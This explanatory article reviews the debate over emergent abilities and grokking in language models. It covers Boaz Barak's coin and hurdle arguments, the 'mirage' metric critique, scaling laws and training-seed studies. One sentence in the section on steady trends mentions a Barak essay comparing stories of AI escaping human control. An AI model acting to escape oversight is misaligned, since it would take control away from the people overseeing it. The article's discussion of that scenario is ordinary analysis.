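# Boaz Barak on emergence and grokking: are sudden gains in AI ability fundamental, a mirage, or both?

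## Sudden jumps in ability and the case that metrics create them

In artificial intelligence research, an emergent ability is an unpredicted skill that small models lack and that seems to appear suddenly in larger models of the same kind. Most reported cases concern large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Researchers have described such jumps in arithmetic, exam questions and programming. Since 2023 they have argued over whether a model's abilities really change abruptly as it grows, or improve steadily but don't register on the usual tests until late. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took up the dispute in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a short post on the blog Windows on Theory. He accepted that many jumps disappear under a different measure but denied that all emergent abilities are a mirage.

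### Loss, scaling laws and test scores

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss at one position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is 0.69 if the probability was one half, 0.11 if it was nine tenths, and zero if it was one. The model's overall loss is the average of these values over a large body of text.

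Researchers can forecast loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They found that loss falls in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Such rules are called scaling laws, and similar ones hold for the amount of training data and for compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found many published estimates hard to reproduce, but reports that with rigorous tuning the laws appear even in models of a few million parameters.

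A model's loss does not show whether it can add two numbers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 models by their loss on general web text. The ranking agreed only weakly with the models' results on six hard reasoning tests (a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). So researchers also score models directly on tasks, which requires choosing a metric.

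A hard metric is all-or-nothing. Exact match gives a point only if the whole answer is right, and the usual multiple-choice grade gives a point only if the model puts more probability on the correct option than on any other. A soft metric gives partial credit. Edit distance counts the token changes, additions and deletions needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. The Brier score, in its simplest form, squares the gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct option. The choice of metric can matter a great deal because, as Stanford HAI points out, exact match treats a sum that is off by one digit the same as one that is off by a billion digits.

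### The case for emergence

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that loss falls smoothly with scale, yet scores on particular tasks can stay near zero and then climb steeply. Its plainest example is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing would score 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

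The two curves are compatible because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change a lot while the average hardly changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. They also infer that harmful abilities might arrive in the same way.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the standard definition of emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of cases, including Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example in its prompt. Its developers suspected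 that the network's design or training objective was at fault, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, later beat chance without any such redesign.

That story is mostly about surprise, but "emergence" usually combines two claims. The first is sharpness, meaning that the score goes from nothing to something over a narrow range of scale. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have said beforehand where the rise would come. Either can hold without the other. Water boils abruptly at a known temperature, and a slow improvement can begin at a point no one foresaw. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei emphasizes unpredictability, since his reasons for interest are that these abilities are hard to predict from small models' curves and that the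 trainer never explicitly asked for them.

The size at which an ability appears can also vary between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while two larger models, Google's 137-billion LaMDA and the 175-billion GPT-3, stayed close to chance. The researchers suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

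An appendix to Wei and colleagues' own paper contains evidence for a rival explanation, that the metric may create the jumps. The team behind BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, had already noticed that loss can improve while a task score stays flat. Using the same method, Wei and colleagues took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence and plotted loss next to the error rate. On the three tasks that required a written answer, models below about 27 billion parameters were wrong nearly 100% of the time, even though their loss on the right answers was falling. The three multiple-choice tasks showed the same pattern. Wei and colleagues did not think this settled the matter, because it did not explain why the scores took off or let them predict at what scale that would happen. On the written tasks, they also saw an "elbow" in the loss, a point where improvement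 sped up, at the same scale as the jump in the score. That is hard to explain if the metric alone creates the jump.

### Grokking

A related surprise can occur within a single training run. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network of about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a form of clock arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to zero after 96. One divided by two is 49 in this system, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The training set contained half of all possible equations, with each number written as an arbitrary symbol that did not indicate its size or order. Within 1,000 training steps, the network was almost perfect on these equations. On the other half, it had very little success until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

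This late jump from chance to near-perfect accuracy on unseen examples is called grokking. It was typical when the training set was barely big enough for the network to find the rule. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose roughly together. Ganguli and colleagues treat grokking as related to emergence, with training time in place of model size. A more gradual score, such as loss, does not straightforwardly turn the jump into steady progress either, because loss on the unseen equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. That does not settle whether something inside the network was improving in the meantime.

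### How a metric can make a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by three Stanford computer scientists, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, sets out the rival explanation in full. It won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper argues that, for a given task and family of models, reported emergent abilities come from the researcher's choice of metric. This claim rests on a short piece of mathematics.

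Suppose that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, as the scaling laws have it. Loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token, so one can turn this round:

probability of getting one token right = exp(−loss)

This also rises smoothly. Now take a task whose answer is L tokens long and score it by exact match. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

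exact match ≈ exp(−loss)^L

Edit distance on the same answers is roughly the expected number of wrong tokens:

edit distance ≈ L × (1 − exp(−loss))

Putting numbers into these formulas for a five-token answer shows how far apart the two scores drift.

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
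| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each row raises the probability per token by 0.2 and lowers edit distance by one token, while exact match rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. Someone who saw only the exact match column would think the model suddenly learned something between the third row and the fourth. Longer answers strengthen the effect, but Miranda pointed out in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), that the exponential already appears with a one-token answer.

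Small tests and a shortage of large models can also make gains look sudden. A model with a true accuracy of 0.2% will most likely score zero on a hundred questions, and a chart will then show it as having no ability. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so any improvement between those two will look like a jump.

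Multiple-choice grades need a slightly different argument, because they don't involve multiplying probabilities. Instead, the grade is a step function. If a model's probability on the right one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its grade on that question goes from 0 to 1, while its Brier score moves only from 0.26 to 0.24. This bears on an objection from Wei and colleagues, who had argued that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain emergence because emergence also appeared on classification tasks.

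### The tests

Schaeffer and colleagues began with the arithmetic tasks that had made emergence famous. They had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same outputs twice. Exact match showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits, while edit distance showed smooth improvement with model size. The researchers then generated more test questions and scored them by exact match. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. The comparison of the two metrics is the best evidence in the paper, because it changes the scoring without changing the outputs. But the curve has only four models, so a kink between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters would not show up.

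For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. They searched BIG-Bench using an existing "emergence score", which is high when the total change in performance across model sizes is much larger than the typical change from one size to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, 4 of the 39 metrics showed emergence, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage would be more informative if we knew how many BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. If most do, most emergence will appear under them whatever its cause. The stronger evidence is that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and the jumps mostly don't appear under the other metrics. When they used the Brier score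 to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared.

Wei and colleagues had already run such a check and got the opposite result. On three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers, the jump still appeared under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which all give some credit for a partly correct text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that partial credit does not make a metric smooth. BLEU is based on matching runs of up to four words and can fall to zero if no run of four matches. In their simulations, raising the error rate per token from 5% to 10% made ROUGE drop sharply. They ran no such simulation for BLEURT, so their reply covers only part of the original finding.

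In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an abrupt "ability" appeared. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get every character in a sequence right to score a point. This proves that a metric can produce a jump from smooth improvement, but not that a metric produced any particular jump in a language model. It does shift the burden of proof to whoever reports one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly makes the metric the first thing to check in any claim of emergence.

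### What the mirage view leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the weak points in their argument. Tokens are not independent, as they say in a footnote, and the error rate varies between tokens. They defend the formula by arguing that its curves resemble the published ones. They also could not query PaLM or the DeepMind models Gopher and Chinchilla, which had all supplied well-known examples of sudden jumps.

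Their claim also became weaker between versions. The May 2023 preprint calls the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the conference version calls it "possibly responsible for some". Both versions say the results don't rule out emergent abilities in language models, and the later one adds that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the workings of neural networks, also concludes that the metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

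Schaeffer and colleagues also concede that the right choice of metric depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether people judge by thresholds. Miranda leans towards partial credit, since a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets marks. A bank's customer would probably not accept the same mistake, and Barak's reply starts from tasks like the bank's, where one wrong step can spoil the whole result.

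## Barak's argument that smooth progress and real thresholds coexist

Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard and works on AI alignment and safety at OpenAI. His post on Windows on Theory begins with the early GPT models, each of which could do things the one before it could not. At some point during its month of training, the first GPT (2018) became able to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative by predicting which of the two descriptions was more likely to come next. GPT-2, with about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, could write long coherent passages. Barak describes emergence much as Wei and colleagues do.

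Barak accepts that a softer metric turns many sudden gains in AI ability into smooth curves. He also mentions two studies of small networks, one of them his own, in which gradual changes inside the network underlay an abrupt change in its score. He imagines an athlete learning to jump a 1-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

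To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the heights of her jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. At an average of 90 centimetres she clears the hurdle about 2% of the time, at 100 centimetres half the time, and at 110 centimetres about 98% of the time. A coach who only counts cleared hurdles sees almost no change for months and then rapid success. Measuring the height of her jumps would let the coach see that success coming.

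### The coins

Barak agrees with the mirage view up to this point, but he disagrees with it about many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, because they consist of several smaller tasks that must all succeed. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, has to get every step right, and a single mistake can make the later steps wrong. Barak compares this to tossing k coins that must all land heads.

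If each of k coins lands heads with probability p, all k land heads with probability p^k. Likewise, a model that gets each step of a 20-step task right with probability 0.80 completes the task about 1% of the time. The success rate rises to 12% at a step accuracy of 0.90, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. Barak takes the idea from Schaeffer and colleagues, but he multiplies probabilities over the steps of a task instead of the tokens of an answer, and concludes that some jumps are real.

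Some results on chains of thought fit this picture. Wei and colleagues report that asking for written-out steps worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models trained with about 10^23 operations, at around 100 billion parameters. Wei suggests that smaller models can't sustain a long chain and that their own steps lead them to errors. The coin example shows how better steps produce a much better result, but not why the steps improved when they did, a gap Wei and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022.

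Real steps also differ from coin flips because their errors can cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine problems out of ten but gets half the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average step accuracy is 0.95, yet it solves 90% of 20-step problems, rather than the 36% expected if errors were independent. A model may also correct its mistakes. If a model with a step accuracy of 0.90 detects every mistake and retries the step once, its effective step accuracy is 0.99, which raises its success rate on 20-step problems from 12% to 82%. Step accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine the chance of finishing the task.

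Barak's last claim is that we may not know how to split a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before we have solved it. Researchers might then forecast exactly the loss of a model trained with N operations, and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with N/10 cannot. Barak offers this as a possibility and gives no example of a task that resisted decomposition. Wei similarly writes that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with under a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours remain unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

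### Sharper, or only later?

Barak plots the chance that k coins all land heads against p, the probability that a single coin does, and then against the logarithm of p, which is loss with its sign reversed. Both curves steepen as k grows. With one coin, p has to rise from 0.10 to 0.90 to take the chance of all heads from 10% to 90%. With 20 coins, it only has to rise from 0.89 to 0.995, and with 100 coins, from 0.977 to 0.999.

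But developers can't buy step accuracy directly. They buy compute, and charts of emergence usually show compute or model size on a logarithmic axis, where each equal distance multiplies the amount by the same factor. A short calculation shows what happens there. Suppose that loss per step falls as a power law in training compute C:

loss per step = (C/c)^(−a)

Here c is a constant that sets the scale, and a determines how quickly the steps improve. Step accuracy is exp(−loss), so for k independent steps:

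success = exp(−k × (C/c)^(−a))

One can move k inside the bracket by replacing c with c × k^(1/a). On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the whole curve right by a factor of k^(1/a) without changing its slope. Under these assumptions, models become able to do longer tasks later than shorter ones, but no more suddenly.

The table takes a loss per step of 0.2 and halves it with each tenfold increase in compute, which makes a about 0.3.

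| Compute | Loss per step | Step accuracy | Success, 25 steps | Success, 50 steps | Success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.2 | 82% | 0.7% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 10× | 0.1 | 90% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 100× | 0.05 | 95% | 29% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 1,000× | 0.025 | 98% | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 10,000× | 0.0125 | 99% | 73% | 54% | 29% |

Each success column repeats the one to its left, one row lower, so when the number of steps doubles, reaching the same success rate takes ten times the compute. Raising success from 10% to 90% takes about 28,000 times more compute whatever the number of steps, so the rise is gradual. Its steepness depends on *a*. If loss per step fell tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, the same rise would take only 22 times more compute.

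GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If the same formula applies to model size, producing this jump would require the loss on a whole answer to fall by nearly half with each doubling of the parameters. The resulting curve gives 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, which fits the smaller models' scores of under 1%. In Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a doubling cuts the average loss on text by only about 5%, so the number of steps can't explain the steep improvement in addition. If the formula is roughly right, the model got better at the individual steps much faster than it got better at predicting text in general.

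Extra steps move the flat part of the curve into the range of losses that useful models have. A one-step task with a success rate of 0.005% would need a loss of 10, about as bad as picking at random from 22,000 tokens. Any useful model does far better. With 50 steps, the same near-zero score appears at a loss of 0.2, when the model gets most individual steps right. Someone testing a series of models on the longer task will therefore see several apparent failures before the score starts to climb.

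### Can the formula forecast a score?

Measured scores follow roughly this shape. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. On twelve benchmarks, minus the logarithm of accuracy fell as a power of training compute, which is the formula above with k absorbed into a constant. The researchers first had to rescale multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses the same form for pass rates, plus a constant for errors that more compute would not remove. The fit doesn't prove that the benchmarks consist of many steps, because a one-step task could follow the same curve.

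Krajewski and colleagues' result counts against a strong reading of Barak's claim. They fitted curves to smaller training runs and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. Their predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. However, they fitted the curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method therefore covers tasks that models have already begun to solve, while Barak is most concerned with those they haven't. They also predicted averages over whole benchmarks. They note that OpenAI found with GPT-4 that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the overall trend was smooth.

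The table shows why it is hard to forecast from near zero. A forecaster might know that loss per step will be 0.05 but not how many steps the task has. With 25 steps the model will succeed 29% of the time, and with 100 steps 0.7% of the time. A forecaster who mistakes one task for the other would be off by a factor of 100 in compute, even with the loss exactly right. This is a simple version of Barak's problem, in which a forecaster who can't break the task into steps knows neither the number of steps, k, nor how hard each one is.

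Running the whole task many times and counting the rare successes gets around this problem without breaking the task into steps. A success rate of 0.7% produces about seven successes in 1,000 attempts, enough to start fitting a curve. At 0.005%, one success takes 20,000 attempts on average, which is practical for sums but probably not for a task that takes days.

### Who sets the hurdle?

A defender of the mirage view could reply that pass/fail is just another metric. If a model gets 19 of 20 steps right, a grader could give it 95% of the marks, and the threshold would disappear. Wei answers that for many tasks only the exact result is useful. For example, 15 plus 23 is 38, and any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary.

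Barak's argument is stronger where nobody chose the threshold. A proof with one false step may prove nothing, whatever score it gets, and a program with one wrong line may not run. In the image experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, the researchers picked the error cutoff and could have picked another.

Still, how much the threshold matters depends on what happens after a failure. If a person can easily repair the program, getting 19 steps out of 20 right is very useful. If failures do little harm and success is easy to check, the model can try again. With a 1% success rate and independent attempts, 300 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. Krajewski and colleagues found that on coding problems, more attempts raised the pass rate along a regular curve, and extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute. The all-or-nothing threshold matters most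 when the first attempt has to work and nobody can repair it.

### Multiple-choice questions

The coin analogy is also hard to reconcile with the published cases. Schaeffer and colleagues note that emergent abilities also appear on tasks that aren't multi-step, and that they appear most often under the multiple-choice grade metric. A multiple-choice question requires one answer, not a chain of 20. The model might need several steps of reasoning to reach that answer, but a test that only compares the probabilities of the options doesn't require any written steps.

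The athlete analogy fits this case better than the coin analogy. A model's answer to a question flips from wrong to right when the correct option overtakes the others, just as a jump succeeds when it clears the hurdle. But a benchmark averages many questions. If the answers flip at different model sizes, the average climbs gradually. A sharp rise in the whole score therefore means that many answers flipped at around the same size, which the athlete analogy doesn't explain.

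The threshold for a correct answer can also change as models grow, because the right option must be more probable than every wrong one. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the right option from 0.10 to 0.20, while a tempting wrong option goes from 0.12 to 0.25. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer but still gets the question wrong. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified this competition as a major reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and checked, question by question, how closely each score tracked training compute.

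On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the other options, the share fell to 40%. Grading answers as right or wrong, as is usual, weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score did not restore it. This qualifies the earlier mirage result, in which the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps, because a soft metric can make a curve look smooth without making results on particular questions predictable.

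So Barak's coin example doesn't cover many of the cases that started the dispute. It applies better to the long real-world tasks he had in mind, but few of those appear in the 2022 lists of emergent abilities.

### Steady trends and separate thresholds

Barak's later writing puts more weight on steady progress. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026), he says capabilities are still improving exponentially, perhaps at a faster rate recently as AI begins to speed up its own development. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) compares two stories of AI escaping human control. Barak finds the one with a chain of increasingly capable systems much more realistic, partly because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability.

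The athlete example is compatible with this, since her jumping height can follow a steady trend while she clears one hurdle after another, each quite abruptly. Barak develops a similar idea in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), which draws on measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. He treats each task as having a difficulty and each model as having a skill, much like the Elo ratings of chess players. As a model's skill passes a task's difficulty, its chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, reaching one half when the two are equal. Steady growth in skill therefore carries models past one threshold after another.

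His claim about prediction fits less well. Barak measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time a person needs for it. If that works, a forecaster can estimate which tasks the next model will solve without decomposing any of them. Barak doesn't consider this route in the 2023 post. Even then, a forecaster who knows that a model succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks doesn't know which ones it will fail. Also, nobody knows how much human time a problem requires if no person has solved it.

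### Where the positions part

Barak's view on whether models themselves change suddenly is fairly close to that of Schaeffer and colleagues. His athlete improves smoothly, and the coin example works even if every step also improves smoothly, so a real threshold in the task is not evidence of a sudden change in the model. However, Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that some jumps remain even in one-step predictions and under continuous metrics. Wei gives the example of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink.

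The clearer disagreement is over whether anyone can forecast success on a whole task. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition is much more predictable than people think. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metric will improve abruptly, or when. By June 2024, Koyejo and his original co-authors were writing, with others, that such predictions remained elusive. They hope that scaling laws for the wrong options might solve the problem for multiple-choice tests, but a long task that nobody knows how to decompose has no list of wrong options.

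## Whether models themselves change suddenly

Barak largely agrees with the mirage paper that a model's underlying ability grows smoothly, and that sharp jumps in scores come from the metric or the task. To check this, researchers have examined networks during training and trained the same network many times. The two studies of small networks that Barak cites found gradual change underneath a jump, but several later experiments found changes that look sudden even on soft metrics.

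### Sparse parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained small networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. The network receives a random string of, say, 50 bits, each +1 or −1. The right answer is the product of three of them, but nobody tells the network which three. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits from 50, and a partly right choice doesn't help. Multiplying two of the right bits and one wrong one gives the correct answer half the time, the same as multiplying three wrong bits.

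Many kinds of network learned the puzzle, and in almost all of them the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. Two results suggest that training was not just changing the network's parameters, or weights, at random until they hit on the right three bits. A random search is at least as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, but none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. The weights also moved steadily away from their starting values while the error was still near 50%, in a way that distinguished these runs from training on pure noise.

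Barak and colleagues explain the plateau with a simplified network. It divides the bits into groups, each containing one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. In the idealised case where training proceeds in infinitely small steps, the weight on each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the other relevant bits. The other weights don't change. With three relevant bits that all start at the same weight w, this gives:

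growth rate of w = w × w = w²

Each doubling of w therefore takes half as long as the one before. The network's answers are barely better than a coin flip until the relevant weights are large enough to outweigh the other bits in their groups. Barak and colleagues prove that as the groups get larger, the share of training time that passes before the error falls to 49% approaches 100%.

A softer metric would not have made the change look much more gradual here, because the loss drops abruptly too, as Barak notes in a figure caption in his Windows on Theory post. The mirage paper's formula assumes that loss falls smoothly, which can be true of average loss on a large body of text but false for a single task.

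The parity network also differs from Barak's athlete, who can already clear lower hurdles when able to jump only 90 centimetres. A network halfway through the plateau can't do anything useful with what it has learned, and its gradual progress is visible only in its weights.

### The circuit that forms before grokking

When Barak and colleagues limited the number of training examples, their parity networks grokked. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues looked for gradual progress in another case of grokking, addition modulo 113. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these pairs but did not solve the others until about 10,000 passes through the data.

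The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It does this at five "key frequencies", which differ in how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it.

Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to define two new measures and tracked them through training. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies, so it shows how well the circle method works by itself. Excluded loss removes them and tests the network on its training pairs, so it shows how well memorisation works without the circle method. They found three phases:

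| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Memorised answers disappear | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the circle method gradually took over from memorisation, but ordinary loss stayed flat on both seen and unseen pairs. The researchers attribute the sudden success that followed to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours the circle method, which uses smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar rule, their networks did not grok.

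This is good evidence of gradual progress beneath a jump, but it was not available early enough to warn of the jump. The researchers needed the finished network to find the key frequencies, and they say their measures can't predict when the jump will happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

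*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when abilities with a known internal precursor will appear in individual training runs of small transformers. The forecasts were made about 15% of training ahead. Over 80 runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the training step at which its precursor appeared. Loss curves helped to rank the runs but gave no advance warning. The method has not yet been shown to work on frontier models, and researchers must know the ability and its precursor beforehand.

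### A threshold in the training loss

Parity and modular addition are toy problems. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They compared test scores with each model's training loss instead of its size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), models of all sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb.

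For GSM8K, the flat stretch could come from the metric, since the maths problems take several steps and Du and colleagues scored only exact answers. The evidence from MMLU and C-Eval is stronger because they also used soft metrics there. The probability of the right option stayed at chance until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this wasn't real progress on the task.

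Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all four options, so lower is better. If each letter is right equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 may only mean that a model no longer favours one letter.

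Du and colleagues apply the same argument to the four BIG-Bench tasks whose jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. They calculate that only the largest model beat blind guessing on those tasks. But they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores, so the objection is not conclusive.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve more than a jump, because the scores rise gradually after the threshold. A defender of the mirage view could accept this and add that the soft metrics cover only two of the four tests. The flat stretch is still a problem for forecasters, since they can't predict the later improvement from the score of a model with a loss above 2.2. They also can't apply the 2.2 threshold to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

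### The same recipe with different seeds

Charts of emergence usually show one training run at each model size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training many times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix each run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data.

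Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of runs that scored above 20% generally rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs suddenly appeared. The researchers take three layers as the minimum size needed for the skill, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

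A gradual rise in the odds of learning a skill can look like a sudden gain in ability. Suppose, for example, that the chance a training run learns a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive model sizes. A developer that trains one model of each size has a 27% chance of first seeing the skill at the second size, 38% at the third and 23% at the fourth. Another developer using the same recipe could easily see it first at a different size.

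Exact match might have created the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the runs still split into two groups. This is a problem both for the mirage view, under which a continuous measure should remove the jump, and for the idea that an ability appears at one particular model size.

Repeating this with large models would be too expensive, so the researchers partly reset two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then trained the whole model further on different mixes of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix. When 10% of the mix was MMLU, the smaller model's runs split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring 25% or higher. The loss on MMLU answers also split, but the training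 loss did not. The larger model consistently scored around 25% or higher on the same mix.

However, a score near 0% is far worse than guessing. According to Zhao and colleagues, those runs had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. The experiment therefore measured relearning how to answer more than acquiring knowledge. Most of the model also started from the same weights every time. For both reasons, the experiment is weak evidence that full training runs of large models would split in the same way.

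Small models may also be unusually erratic. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that 7.9% of randomly chosen training settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Changing the settings differs from changing the seed, but both results are reasons for caution about extrapolating from small networks. But larger networks don't always vary less between runs. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions. Those with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy, while most of those with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%.

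Zhao and colleagues found that runs with similar training loss could end up in different groups, which is in some tension with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same training loss had the same test scores. Perhaps long training on varied text reduces the role of chance, or perhaps Du and colleagues would also have seen models split into groups if they had trained many copies of each one near the threshold.

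### Attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size, each using a different random seed. In one test, the model saw a sequence of numbers that began to repeat and had to continue it. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed.

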